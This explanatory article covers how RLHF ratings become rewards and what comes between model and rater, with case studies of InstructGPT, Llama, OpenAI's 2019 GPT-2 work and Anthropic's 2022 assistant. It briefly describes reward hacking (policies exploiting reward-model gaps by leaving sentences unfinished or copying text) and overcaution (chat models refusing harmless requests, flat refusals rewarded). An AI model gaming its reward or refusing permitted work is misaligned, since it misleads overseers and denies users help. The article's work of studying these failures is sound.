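# What human raters see in reinforcement learning from human feedback

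## How a human rating becomes a reward, and what can come between the model and the rater

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, chiefly language models, on people's judgments of their outputs. A rater compares two or more responses to the same prompt and picks the best one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with RLHF, and developers of most leading assistants have used the method since.

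Raters do not always see what the language model generated. Software may have picked one of many samples, shortened it, replaced it, or hidden the searches and reasoning that led to it. The reward model takes as input only the text that developers saved with the rater's choice, which may differ from both what the language model generated and what the rater saw.

### From pretrained model to reward model

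Training starts from a pretrained model, often called the base model, which is a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Such a model continues a prompt, which is different from answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had RLHF and other further training, gave the name and the dates of his presidency, then stopped.

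The first step after pretraining is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to a set of prompts and developers train the model to imitate them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became standard. But ideal answers are slow and expensive to write, and for tone or politeness there is no single right answer to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, justify the next step by arguing that it is often much easier to compare two answers than to write one.

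Raters rank several responses to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues showed them between four and nine at a time; ranking four responses yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. The reward model begins as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. The developers replace the layer that predicts the next token with an output that gives a single number for the prompt and response together.

What connects the numbers to the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

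P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.8, the difference is 1.2, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is σ(1.2) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 77%. The loss for the pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.26 if the rater picked A and 1.46 if the rater picked B. Training lowers the average loss over thousands of pairs, so the responses that raters prefer tend to get higher scores.

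Only the difference between two scores matters here, so scores of 102.0 and 100.8 would give the same 77%. The scale therefore has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting all scores so that the human-written demonstrations had an average score of zero.

The formula is popular, but how well it fits is less clear. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that it came from matching players in games, and that nobody had explained why it should work when raters compare so few of the possible responses. They then prove a convergence rate for reward models of this kind. Raters' choices are also noisy. InstructGPT raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training data 72% of the time and those of other raters 70% of the time.

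For the fitted scores to be valid, the text entered into the formula for each response must also be the text that the rater judged.

### The penalty for drift

The last stage adjusts the language model itself. Researchers call the model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, which here is a whole response. The policy generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the responses that scored well. No rater takes part in this stage, and the 31,000 prompts InstructGPT used for it had no human labels.

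A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the raters, and hard optimization against it turns up its errors. Lambert's examples of the result include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and long confident answers that help nobody. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the supervised fine-tuned one. They maximize the average, over prompts x and responses y sampled from the policy, of

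r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

Here π(y|x) is the probability of the response under the policy, π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the reference model, and β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for drifting from the reference model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Suppose training has made response A 400 times as probable as it was under the reference model and has left B's probability unchanged. A's score is 2.0 and B's is 0.8. The natural logarithm of 400 is about 6, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.6, which leaves A with 1.4. That is still higher than B's score, so training raises A's probability further. At β = 0.5 the penalty is 3.0, which leaves A with −1.0, so training lowers its probability.

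There is an exact point at which these pushes balance. Lambert derives it by rewriting the objective as a KL divergence between the policy and one particular distribution, plus a term that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is that distribution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference policy toward high-reward responses. The tilt can be steep. A score gap of 1.2 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 11 at β = 0.5, and by more than 160,000 at β = 0.1. An error in the scores gets the same amplification as a real difference in quality. (The arbitrary zero does no harm, since a constant added to every score cancels in Z(x).)

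Most RLHF implementations had a penalty of this kind as of 2026, according to Lambert. Some training for long reasoning omits it. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, dropped the penalty because a reasoning model may have to end up far from where it began. It also used a rule instead of a learned reward, comparing the final answer with the known correct answer. Another variant, direct preference optimization, trains the policy directly on the stored pairs without a separate reward model, but those pairs must still contain what the rater judged.

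### Pretrained model, policy and deployed system

When raters judge something other than the finished product, it is usually a fine-tuned model rather than the base model. In the InstructGPT work, most of the comparisons were of outputs from supervised policies, and some were of outputs from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Raters also compared the pretrained GPT-3 with the largest InstructGPT model and preferred the InstructGPT model 85% of the time, but that comparison evaluated the result and supplied no training labels.

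The reason for this is practical. Comparing two rambling continuations would reveal little about which of two real answers is better, and a reward model is most reliable on text like its training data. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the reward model's accuracy can fall quickly as the policy changes, so Meta's developers gathered comparisons from the latest version of the chat model before each new round. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, calls such data "on-policy" in a loose sense, because it comes from the current family of models, though not necessarily from the exact version in training.

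Writers often use "base" loosely. Lambert writes at one point that RLHF starts from "a strong pretrained base model", though he says elsewhere that the reference model is most often the instruction-tuned one. The better contrast is between the policy and the deployed system. The policy keeps changing during training, so even a rater who sees its raw text is normally judging an earlier version than the one users eventually get.

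The deployed system consists of the policy, the system prompt (standing instructions the developer places ahead of the user's message), filters, tools, any reranking of candidate answers, and the interface. The parts around the policy can change behavior a good deal, so someone who sees only a refusal cannot tell which part caused it. In 2023 people shared examples of chat models that refused harmless requests, such as how to "kill" a Linux process, and many blamed too much RLHF. Lambert objects that such refusals also reflected deployment settings like the system prompt, and that modern chat applications add separate safety filters that intercept prompts and responses.

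Some raters are users of the deployed system, and they judge answers that have passed through the whole product. For example, ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which one they prefer, and some other chat products offer a thumbs-up button.

### One response, from generation to label

Suppose the prompt asks how many people live in Iceland, and the policy has a search tool. The developer makes some choices before the policy responds. Ouyang and colleagues removed training prompts that contained personal information, used at most 200 prompts from any one user, and told raters to skip very unclear tasks. The developer also decides whether to run the policy with the same system prompt and tools as the product.

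The policy then generates some reasoning, issues a search, receives a page of results and writes a three-sentence answer. The raw sample is everything the policy generated, verbatim. The search results came from outside, and software may have shortened them before the policy received them, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text.

One option for the developer is *selection*, which means choosing which samples the rater sees without changing any of them. For example, the policy might produce four answers to the Iceland question, and software might pass on only the one that an existing reward model scores highest (best-of-n sampling, with n = 4). The rater still sees real samples from the policy, but their distribution differs from the policy's. If one answer in ten has a blatant fault, and the software always passes on an answer without it if there is one, the rater sees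 the fault only when all four samples have it, which happens once in 10,000 prompts.

*Alteration* means changing or replacing a sample before the rater sees it. Software might cut the answer off after its second sentence, turn its formatting marks into bold type and a table, or replace it with a stock refusal. A safety filter is doing selection if it discards a response and lets another sample through, but alteration if it substitutes a prepared message.

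With *concealment*, the display leaves out part of what the model did to produce the answer. The rater reads the three sentences about Iceland but not the search or reasoning behind them. Unlike with a shortened answer, the rater may see the whole answer but still can't tell whether the figure came from the search results or had no source.

The displayed output is what finally appears on the rater's screen. The interface also has some influence, although Lambert notes that researchers have not studied its effects well. For example, he says users can think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast. The rater then makes a choice, perhaps on a graded scale. One early Anthropic interface had eight steps, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, and the developers reduced the answer to a binary label before training the reward model.

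The label is then saved with a stored text of the two responses, which could be the raw samples with all their reasoning, the final answers alone, or the words as the rater saw them. The reward model learns to predict the rater's choice from this stored text alone, and during reinforcement learning it scores new outputs that may not have been processed in the same way. The Bradley-Terry formula describes what happened if the raw sample, displayed output and stored text are identical, but if they differ, the reward model can credit or blame words the rater never read, or miss what decided the choice.

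Developers seldom publish enough to check. Lambert counts the collection of preference data among the most opaque parts of RLHF, and as of 2026 he knew of no open model whose makers had released fully open human preference data along with the methods behind it. For any particular system, four questions have to be put to whatever documents exist:

1. What produced the text: a pretrained model, a fine-tuned policy (and which version of it), or a whole product?
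2. What did the developers or their software do to the text before the rater saw it?
3. Which text did they store with the label?
4. What did they deploy?

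## InstructGPT and Llama: raters rank samples from the model

In the simplest case, the policy generates several responses, raters read them exactly as generated, and the developers store the same text with the ranking. InstructGPT comes close to this, and OpenAI described its rating procedure in a long appendix. Meta used the same basic method for Llama 2 and Llama 3, but took responses from several models, and Llama 3's raters rewrote some of them.

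### InstructGPT's raters and their screen

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked responses, and wrote answers to delicate prompts. They also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and ranking, and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers.

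In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three jobs a rater could have: extending the designers' judgment to cases they have no time for, giving independent evidence about some fact, or deciding with authority as a representative of the public. Coyne treats a test like this, which checks raters against the designers' own labels, as a clear sign that their job is to extend the designers' judgment. Ouyang and colleagues more or less accept this description, since they write that they aligned the model partly to their own preferences, which they passed on through written instructions and a shared chat room.

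The training set for the reward model had about 33,000 prompts. Customers wrote 26,584 of them in the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where OpenAI warned them that it might train on what they typed. The raters wrote the other 6,623. Raters ranked several responses to each prompt, so there were roughly ten times as many pairs of responses as prompts. These pairs overlap, because each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight of them. When the developers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, so they kept all the pairs from a prompt together as a single training example.

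Raters worked through two screens. The first showed the prompt with one response, and the rater scored the response's quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, would be inappropriate for a customer assistant, contained sexual or violent content, gave harmful advice, or expressed a moral judgment. After doing this for every response, the rater sorted the responses from best to worst on a second screen, which showed them side by side as cards. OpenAI encouraged ties between responses of similar quality and dropped the tied pairs when training the reward model.

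In the published screenshot, the responses are summaries of a news article about parrots, and the text on one card stops mid-sentence. Either the card was too small for the text or the sample ended there. The cutoff probably made little difference, because the rater had already read each response on its own screen.

OpenAI hired a separate group of raters without the screening test and didn't use their labels for training. These raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the training raters did. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so it usually couldn't tell whether other raters would have chosen differently.

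### Instructions, and what raters could not know

The appendix includes a page of instructions from the final evaluation. Under these instructions, responses should be helpful, truthful and harmless, but truthfulness and harmlessness matter more than helpfulness for most tasks. In borderline cases, raters should ask themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant. When raters labeled the training data, however, they were told to put helpfulness to the user first, so the reward model learned from labels made under the opposite priority.

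When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave several tips, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to the priority on helpfulness in training. They also suspect that the model learned to hedge on easy questions because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about uncertainty. For example, it replied that nobody could accurately predict what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed.

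Raters also didn't know how people would use a response. Early in the project, they had to mark whether outputs were "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about use, so the developers replaced that question with the narrower questions about violence, sexual content and so on.

A later OpenAI experiment shows how missing context can distort a ranking. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that some raters, when ranking responses to requests about self-harm, favored those that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would have been useless to people in other countries. Nothing in this account suggests that anyone had altered the responses, so the raters could have read every word the model wrote and still have taught the reward model to prefer a US number for everyone. Mu and colleagues blame underspecified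 instructions, which leave raters to rely on their personal biases.

Fixing an error like this often means relabeling old data or collecting new data, so they moved part of the job away from raters. They wrote the desired behavior as short propositions, such as "Response contains a short apology", and had a language model estimate the probability that each was true. Then they added a weighted sum to the ordinary reward:

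R_total(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σ w_i φ_i(p, c).

Here p is the prompt, c is the response, R_rm is the score from a reward model trained on raters' judgments of helpfulness alone, and each φ_i is a feature such as the probability of one proposition. The researchers fitted the weights w_i to synthetic comparisons and labeled only 518 responses, which they used to tune the grader's prompts. On a measure that combines safety and usefulness, this method scored 97.1, against 91.7 for a baseline that used human safety feedback. But a baseline trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8, so the human safety feedback had lowered the combined score, and part of the method's gain over the first baseline came from not using that feedback.

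### Which InstructGPT the raters judged

Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from supervised policies, so before the final reinforcement learning began, the reward model had learned mainly from the outputs of models that imitated human demonstrations. OpenAI used one 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the same ratings shaped all three. Customers had also written their prompts for an earlier model, a supervised version of InstructGPT that OpenAI released as a beta in early 2021.

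Ouyang and colleagues describe several steps that could affect what raters saw. They removed personal information, excluded prompts longer than 1,000 tokens, and limited responses to 1,000 tokens. A response limit normally stops the model during generation, so the raw sample, the displayed output and the stored text all end at the same place.

The InstructGPT paper mentions no filter on the responses shown to raters, but one may have existed, because developers can leave routine software out of a paper. Some indirect evidence suggests that any filter wasn't strict. The rating screen asked about sexual and violent content, OpenAI chose raters partly for their ability to spot sensitive text, and the developers write that they allowed the model to produce harmful responses if users asked for them. However, several of the yes-or-no labels came up too rarely to show significant differences between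 models. A filter could cause that, but so could ordinary customer prompts, few of which ask for anything violent.

The InstructGPT paper describes the reward model's input as the prompt and the response, and mentions no processing between the rating and the training. Raters therefore probably saw raw samples, and OpenAI probably stored the same text. Users may not have seen the model's output in that form, because OpenAI's customers built their own products on InstructGPT, with their own prompts. The raters never saw those products.

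### Two models for each Llama prompt

Llama 2's raters wrote their own prompts and then chose between two responses. To make the responses more varied, Meta's developers took them from two variants of the model and changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. They gathered about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, according to *Llama 2*, and the conversations averaged almost four turns.

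Both responses are still raw samples, but comparing samples from two variants differs from comparing two samples from one policy. If one variant tends to write longer answers, raters will often choose between a long answer and a short one, whereas the reward model later has to score many long answers from the same policy. Those answers are probably more alike, and reward models do worst on similar pairs. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of choices correctly when raters had called one response "significantly better", but only 54.7% (guessing would get 50%) when they called it "negligibly better" or were unsure.

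The developers used these degrees of preference in training. They subtracted a margin m from the difference in scores, which made the loss for a pair

−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m ),

with a larger m for stronger preferences. Take scores of 2.0 and 0.8 again. Without a margin, the loss is 0.26. With a margin of 1, the model has to predict the choice from a difference of only 0.2, and the loss rises to 0.60, so training pushes the two scores further apart.

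For Llama 3, Meta removed the margin because it helped less as the amount of data grew. Meta also kept a pair only if the rater had called the chosen response "better" or "significantly better" (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The reward model was therefore not trained on "slightly better" judgments, even if a rater had spent several minutes on one.

Llama 3's pairs also came from two models, which could differ in both training data and alignment method. Some of these models were specialized. For programming, Meta continued pretraining a copy of the partly trained model on a trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code, and used this "code expert" to collect ratings. It used a multilingual expert in the same way for other languages until the main model had finished pretraining. In these fields, raters therefore judged samples from a model related to the one Meta released. In each of six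 rounds of training, Meta trained the reward model on all the ratings collected so far, but for direct preference optimization (DPO) it used mainly the latest batches, which were closer to the current policy.

Some of the text came from sources other than Meta's models. Llama 2's developers added public datasets, including comparisons that Anthropic and OpenAI had collected and others from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They acknowledged that the reward was supposed to capture preferences about Llama 2's outputs, not those of "*any model*". But they kept the extra data because they saw no harm from it and thought it might make the reward model harder to exploit.

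*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human preferences, contains responses from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, rather than from a single policy. Two different models answered each prompt, and three to five people independently rated each pair of responses. In longer conversations, the developers also replaced the assistant's earlier replies with new ones. Raters saw only the new replies and judged the last one. Someone can train a reward model on this data and apply it to a policy whose outputs the raters never saw.

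### Responses that raters edit

Llama 3's procedure had an extra step. After choosing the better response, a rater could improve it, either by editing the text directly or by giving the model feedback and having it try again. The reward model then learned from a ranking of three responses:

edited > chosen > rejected.

Suppose the question is again how many people live in Iceland. The better of the two answers gives the right figure, but it opens with two sentences of padding and doesn't mention the year. The rater deletes the padding and adds the year. The edited and chosen answers differ only in those two respects, so the pair gives the reward model precise information about what the rater wanted. Two separate samples would usually differ in many ways, making it harder for the reward model to learn which differences mattered.

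However, the edited answer is no longer a sample from the model's answers to the original prompt. If the rater edited it by hand, the policy might almost never produce it. If the model rewrote it, the model was responding to a different prompt that included the rater's criticism. The preference for the edited answer is also different evidence from a rater's choice between two samples, because the procedure automatically ranks the edited version first, even if the edit introduced a mistake.

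So raters are still judging the model's own output in the chosen and rejected responses, but the edited response comes partly from the rater and not from the policy alone. This differs from software altering a response before the rater sees it, because the rater knows what has changed and Meta stores the version the rater approved. The stored text therefore matches what the rater saw.

The effect of raters' edits depends on how developers use the ranking. Meta used Llama 3's reward model to pick the best of 10 to 30 samples for further fine-tuning, where the edits could only influence which of the model's own responses it picked. But DPO raises the probability of the preferred text itself. Meta set β to 0.1 for DPO, so by the formula for the best policy, an edited answer 1,000 times less probable than the original would need a score only 0.69 higher to become equally probable (0.1 × ln(1,000)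 ≈ 0.69). In principle, a rater's own wording could therefore shape the model quite strongly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the three-way ranking as input to the reward model but does not specify whether edited responses also went into DPO, or how many there were.

Meta used a different form of editing to train Llama 3 to use tools such as a search engine. A single answer could involve several messages, including a call to the tool and reasoning about the result. Raters compared two versions of each message, so they judged the tool calls as well as the final answer. If both versions had major problems, the rater edited one. The better or edited message then became part of the conversation, and the model continued from there. Raters could not rank or edit what the tools returned.

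This gives the reward much more detail about the work behind an answer, but it also changes the context in which the model writes its next message. Suppose the model searches for Ireland instead of Iceland, and the rater corrects the search. The model still writes the next message, but now it starts from a correct search. With a user, the conversation would continue from the mistake, so the ratings contain less evidence about how well the model recovers.

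Meta also used automatic rules to remove or modify training data with undesirable patterns, such as too many emojis or exclamation points. Meta describes these rules as applying to its training data in general, so it isn't clear whether they changed responses that people had rated. If they did, the stored text would differ from what the rater saw.

### Safety classifiers outside the model

Anyone can download Llama's weights and build a product with them. Meta supplies a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard, which can check both prompts and responses, but each developer decides whether to use it. Two products with the same Llama policy can therefore respond differently to the same dangerous request if only one uses the classifier. A rater who judges the policy's raw response is judging the policy without any filter a developer might add.

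A separate classifier can also be used in training without hiding anything from raters. Mu and colleagues used a moderation model to find prompts that asked for unsafe content, which they needed for reinforcement learning. They don't describe using it to screen responses before raters saw them.

The safety ratings for Llama 2 show that Meta did not strictly filter the model's responses before raters saw them. Meta had raters write adversarial prompts for the safety data and mark whether each response was safe. Both responses were unsafe in 35% of the pairs, and only the rejected one was unsafe in another 18%. Raters therefore saw at least one unsafe response in more than half of the pairs, which gave the reward model many examples of responses to score low.

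Meta did filter the raters' choices. It left out every pair in which the rater had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one because, according to *Llama 2*, people would also prefer the safer response. The safety reward model was therefore never trained on choices in which a rater thought a safe refusal was worse than an unsafe answer. In Coyne's terms, this treats raters as an extension of the designers, who can overrule them whenever the two disagree.

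## OpenAI's 2019 experiments: raters see text cut at a full stop

Three years before InstructGPT, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on human choices. Software discarded some samples and shortened the rest before anyone rated them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the project, which used a 774-million-parameter version of the model on four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a passage from a book, and raters from Scale AI picked the happiest continuation for one task and the most vividly descriptive for the second. In the other two, it summarized news articles or Reddit posts.

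Raters picked the best of four samples and did not rank the other three. The reward model's probability that they would pick response b was

P(b) = e^(r_b) / (e^(r_0) + e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3)),

which is the Bradley-Terry formula extended from two options to four.

OpenAI did not first train the main models to imitate human demonstrations, so raters started by judging samples from the pretrained model (for the book passages, after some extra training on books). In "offline" runs they judged only those samples, while in "online" runs OpenAI kept sending them samples from the latest policy. The two methods worked about equally well for the book passages, where 5,000 choices were enough. Raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description.

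### How the cut worked

Each book excerpt was 32 to 64 tokens long and ended at a full stop. The model then generated exactly 24 tokens, so a sample could break off mid-sentence. If the sample had a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, software deleted everything after it and sent the rest to the raters. If not, the software discarded the sample and drew another. Ziegler and colleagues call this redrawing "rejection sampling", a name that other developers use for best-of-n sampling, but their method uses no reward model and checks only the position of the full stop.

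They admit that the rule is a crude approximation of the end of a sentence. They chose it because it was easy to build into reinforcement learning and good enough to make the raters' task somewhat easier.

Here is an invented example from the happiness task, which counts each word and each full stop as one token. The excerpt ends "Mara pushed open the door of the bakery." The model's first sample is:

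"She breathed in the warm sweet air and laughed and danced and sang and hugged the smiling baker and kissed his happy laughing children"

That is 24 tokens without a full stop, so the software discards it. The second sample is:

"The smell of warm bread met her at once. Her grandmother looked up from the oven and smiled. Then the roof fell"

The first full stop, at token 10, comes too early to count, so the software cuts the text at the next one, at token 20. Raters compare the two cheerful sentences that remain with three other continuations, and they don't see the part about the roof. Redrawing counts as selection and cutting as alteration, even though the cut leaves the remaining words unchanged.

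The results could look odd. In one published sample, a man introduces himself as Detective Inspector Jones, and the text stops before the closing quotation mark.

### Why samples without a full stop scored −1

During reinforcement learning, the software gave samples that failed the test a fixed reward of −1, whatever score the reward model would have given them. It didn't redraw these samples.

The discarded bakery sample shows what the policy could be rewarded for without the rule. Every text that raters compared ended in a full stop, so their choices could not teach the reward model that a sentence should end. Their choices had taught it to reward laughing, dancing and kissing, so it might give the endless sentence 2.0 and the two finished sentences 1.2. At β = 0.15, where OpenAI's released code starts, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of the endless sentence over the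 finished ones by e^(0.8/0.15), or about 200. The policy would learn to fill all 24 tokens with happy words without ending the sentence, and no rater in an offline run would see the result. With the rule, the endless sentence gets −1 and trails by 2.2, which multiplies the odds in favor of the finished sentences by more than two million.

The penalty score of −1 is not always low enough to discourage the policy from leaving out the full stop. Ziegler and colleagues scaled the reward model so that the original model's samples had an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If those scores followed a bell curve, about 16% of finished continuations would score below −1, and the policy could score higher in those cases by leaving out the full stop. This should matter less as training raises the scores of finished text.

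### Which text the reward model scored

The 2019 paper describes the reward as a function of the excerpt and the continuation, but it doesn't spell out whether the continuation is the cut version. The code that OpenAI released with it does. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a close study of that code by a company that hosts AI models and software, lists the steps:

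1. The policy generates the full 24 tokens.
2. The software finds the first full stop in the permitted range and replaces everything after it with padding, a filler token that contains no text.
3. The reward model scores the shortened text.
4. If there was no full stop in the range, the software replaces the score with −1.

So the reward model scored the same cut text that raters saw. According to a comment in the code, only responses that pass the full-stop test go to humans. Hugging Face's researchers ran the original program alongside their own version and got nearly identical learning curves on the book tasks, so they are unlikely to have misread these steps.

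In the bakery example, "Then the roof fell" does not affect the score. If OpenAI had scored the uncut text, the reward model's scores would have depended partly on leftover fragments of a kind that no rater had read.

The policy can still generate any text after the full stop, but training doesn't reward it for writing anything unusual there. All endings that follow the same cut text get the same score, so under the formula for the best policy, their relative probabilities stay the same as in the original model. Someone who runs the trained model without the cut should get a cheerful sentence or two, then a few words much like the original model's. OpenAI released the code and a smaller trained model rather than a finished product, so whoever used them decided whether to make the cut.

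### Later versions of the cut

Newer systems mostly cut at a special token that the model generates to mark the end of its text. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt a summarization project that OpenAI published in 2020. They always generated a fixed number of tokens, deleted whatever followed the end token, scored what remained, and gave a score of −1 if the end token was missing. They suspect that OpenAI did the same, because summaries from its released model always ended properly and stayed under 48 tokens.

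This cut is less crude than the one from 2019, since it removes only text after the model's end token. The reward model in this design learns to give a valid score only at that token. In one example that Huang and colleagues print, the scores at most earlier tokens lie between about −4 and −7, while the end token gets 0.65. A summary without an end token therefore has no defined score, so the software assigns the penalty instead. The penalty also discourages summaries that run past the length limit.

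As of July 2026, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely available training program, still recommended a version of this rule that subtracts a fixed amount from the score instead of replacing it. With a penalty of 1, an unfinished summary that scores 3 would get a reward of 2, whereas the 2019 rule would give it −1. The difference seldom matters if unfinished text nearly always scores below zero, as in Huang and colleagues' models.

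Developers can also cut text after it has been rated. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues shortened the responses in existing preference datasets and trained reward models on the shortened text. Reward models trained on only the first half of each response, or less, did as well as those trained on full responses, and sometimes better. This suggests that much of what separates a preferred response from a rejected one appears early. But the labels in those datasets compared full responses, so a label could depend on a mistake in the part that was cut. In the 2019 experiments, OpenAI cut the text before rating, so the reward model was trained on the same text the raters saw.

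### Summaries that copy

For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues cut each sample at a line break between tokens 55 and 75. If a sample had no line break in that range, they redrew it before showing it to raters, and in reinforcement learning they gave it a score of −1. They also cut the articles and posts to 500 tokens, then trimmed them back to the last line break, so that raters would read whole sentences.

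The best-known result from these tasks, which has little to do with the cut, is that the model mostly copied. After 60,000 labels, collected online, it copied whole sentences 71% of the time on the Reddit posts (a dataset called TL;DR, for "too long; didn't read") and 98% of the time on the CNN/Daily Mail news articles, though nothing in its design required it to copy. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written reference summaries in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles.

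The trained model's summaries of news articles began with the article's first three words 77.6% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". Ziegler and colleagues call models that copy selectively "smart copiers", though they note that the original model skipped these openings too. Raters preferred a plain copy of the text's first three sentences to the trained model's summary 55% of the time on Reddit posts and 60% on news.

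Copying did keep the summaries true. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a blog post about the project, gives the share of sentences that don't appear in the source, along with the number of summaries, out of 30, that the researchers judged accurate:

| Model | New sentences, Reddit | New sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96.3% | 91.7% | 6 | 6 |
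| Trained on human choices | 29.0% | 2.5% | 26 | 29 |
| Trained to imitate references | 96.9% | 83.6% | 8 | 19 |
| Trained on references, then choices | 94.0% | 69.6% | 11 | 20 |

Ziegler and colleagues' first explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They asked raters to penalize information that wasn't in the text, but didn't ask them to penalize copying. The original model sometimes copied, and was rewarded because it was accurate when it did. On this explanation, the raters did what OpenAI asked, but the instructions were incomplete.

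But the human-written summaries, which the researchers thought were accurate and captured the overall message better, also lost badly. Their second explanation is that checking for copying is quick. A rater who finds a summary's sentences in the article can approve it without working out whether it covers the main points, whereas checking a paraphrase takes careful reading. The blog post describes the shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it."

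The second explanation accounts for more of the results, although nobody watched the raters at work. Agreement rates offer only weak support for it. In the paper's appendix, two raters picked the same Reddit summary out of four 46% of the time, while a rater and a researcher did so 38% of the time. A shortcut that raters shared and researchers didn't would produce such a gap. However, the 38% figure has a margin of error of five points. The main text also gives 46% as the agreement between researchers and raters, so one of the passages must be wrong.

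The cuts may still have affected the ratings. A person who summarized a whole news article could mention something from its later paragraphs, which a rater who saw only the first 500 tokens would have to treat as made up. The line-break rule also made the model's summaries at least roughly 55 tokens long, while human writers had no such minimum, and raters may have preferred the fuller text.

Online data collection made it hard to catch raters who took shortcuts. OpenAI typically needed each label back within about 30 minutes, and by the time Scale AI identified a careless rater, the reward model could already have been trained on some of that person's choices. Scale AI tested its raters with questions whose answers trusted raters had agreed on, but the test questions used samples from the original model, so raters could tell them from the real ones as the policy changed.

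Raters also had no way to raise an alarm. In one run, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The instructions for the happiness task told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem after it had finished. They later suggested giving every rater a way to stop the run, like the cord that workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull.

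The copying result comes from OpenAI's own runs. Hugging Face's researchers had difficulty reproducing it in their one summarization run, which used the original code and took almost four days. The reward went up, but the model overfitted in some other way.

Ziegler and colleagues planned to collect future labels in batches, which would leave time to check them before training. They also proposed asking raters to describe what was wrong with a summary, or to suggest a correction, instead of choosing among four flawed ones. Raters who disagree about which flaw is worst may still agree that the flaws each of them describes are real.

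## Anthropic's 2022 assistant: raters see the best of sixteen samples

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, which now makes the Claude models, trained chat assistants with up to 52 billion parameters. For part of its data, Anthropic drew several samples for each response, most often 16, and showed raters only the one that a reward model scored highest. This selection was much stricter than in OpenAI's 2019 experiments, where software redrew a sample only if it lacked a full stop in the right place.

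### Two responses at every turn

Raters held open-ended conversations with the model. A rater typed a message, saw two responses and marked which was better and by how much. The conversation continued from the chosen response, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

The task had two versions. For helpfulness, raters asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response. For red-teaming, they tried to expose the model's faults by getting it to say something harmful, and picked the *more harmful* response. Harmlessness training therefore treated the response they rejected as the better one.

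Red-teaming conversations got worse with every turn because they always continued from the more harmful response. This let raters explore how badly the model could behave, but Bai and colleagues concluded that it was a poor way to teach good behavior. A flat refusal was enough to score well, and the data had few examples of anything better, such as explaining why a request was harmful. Some early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

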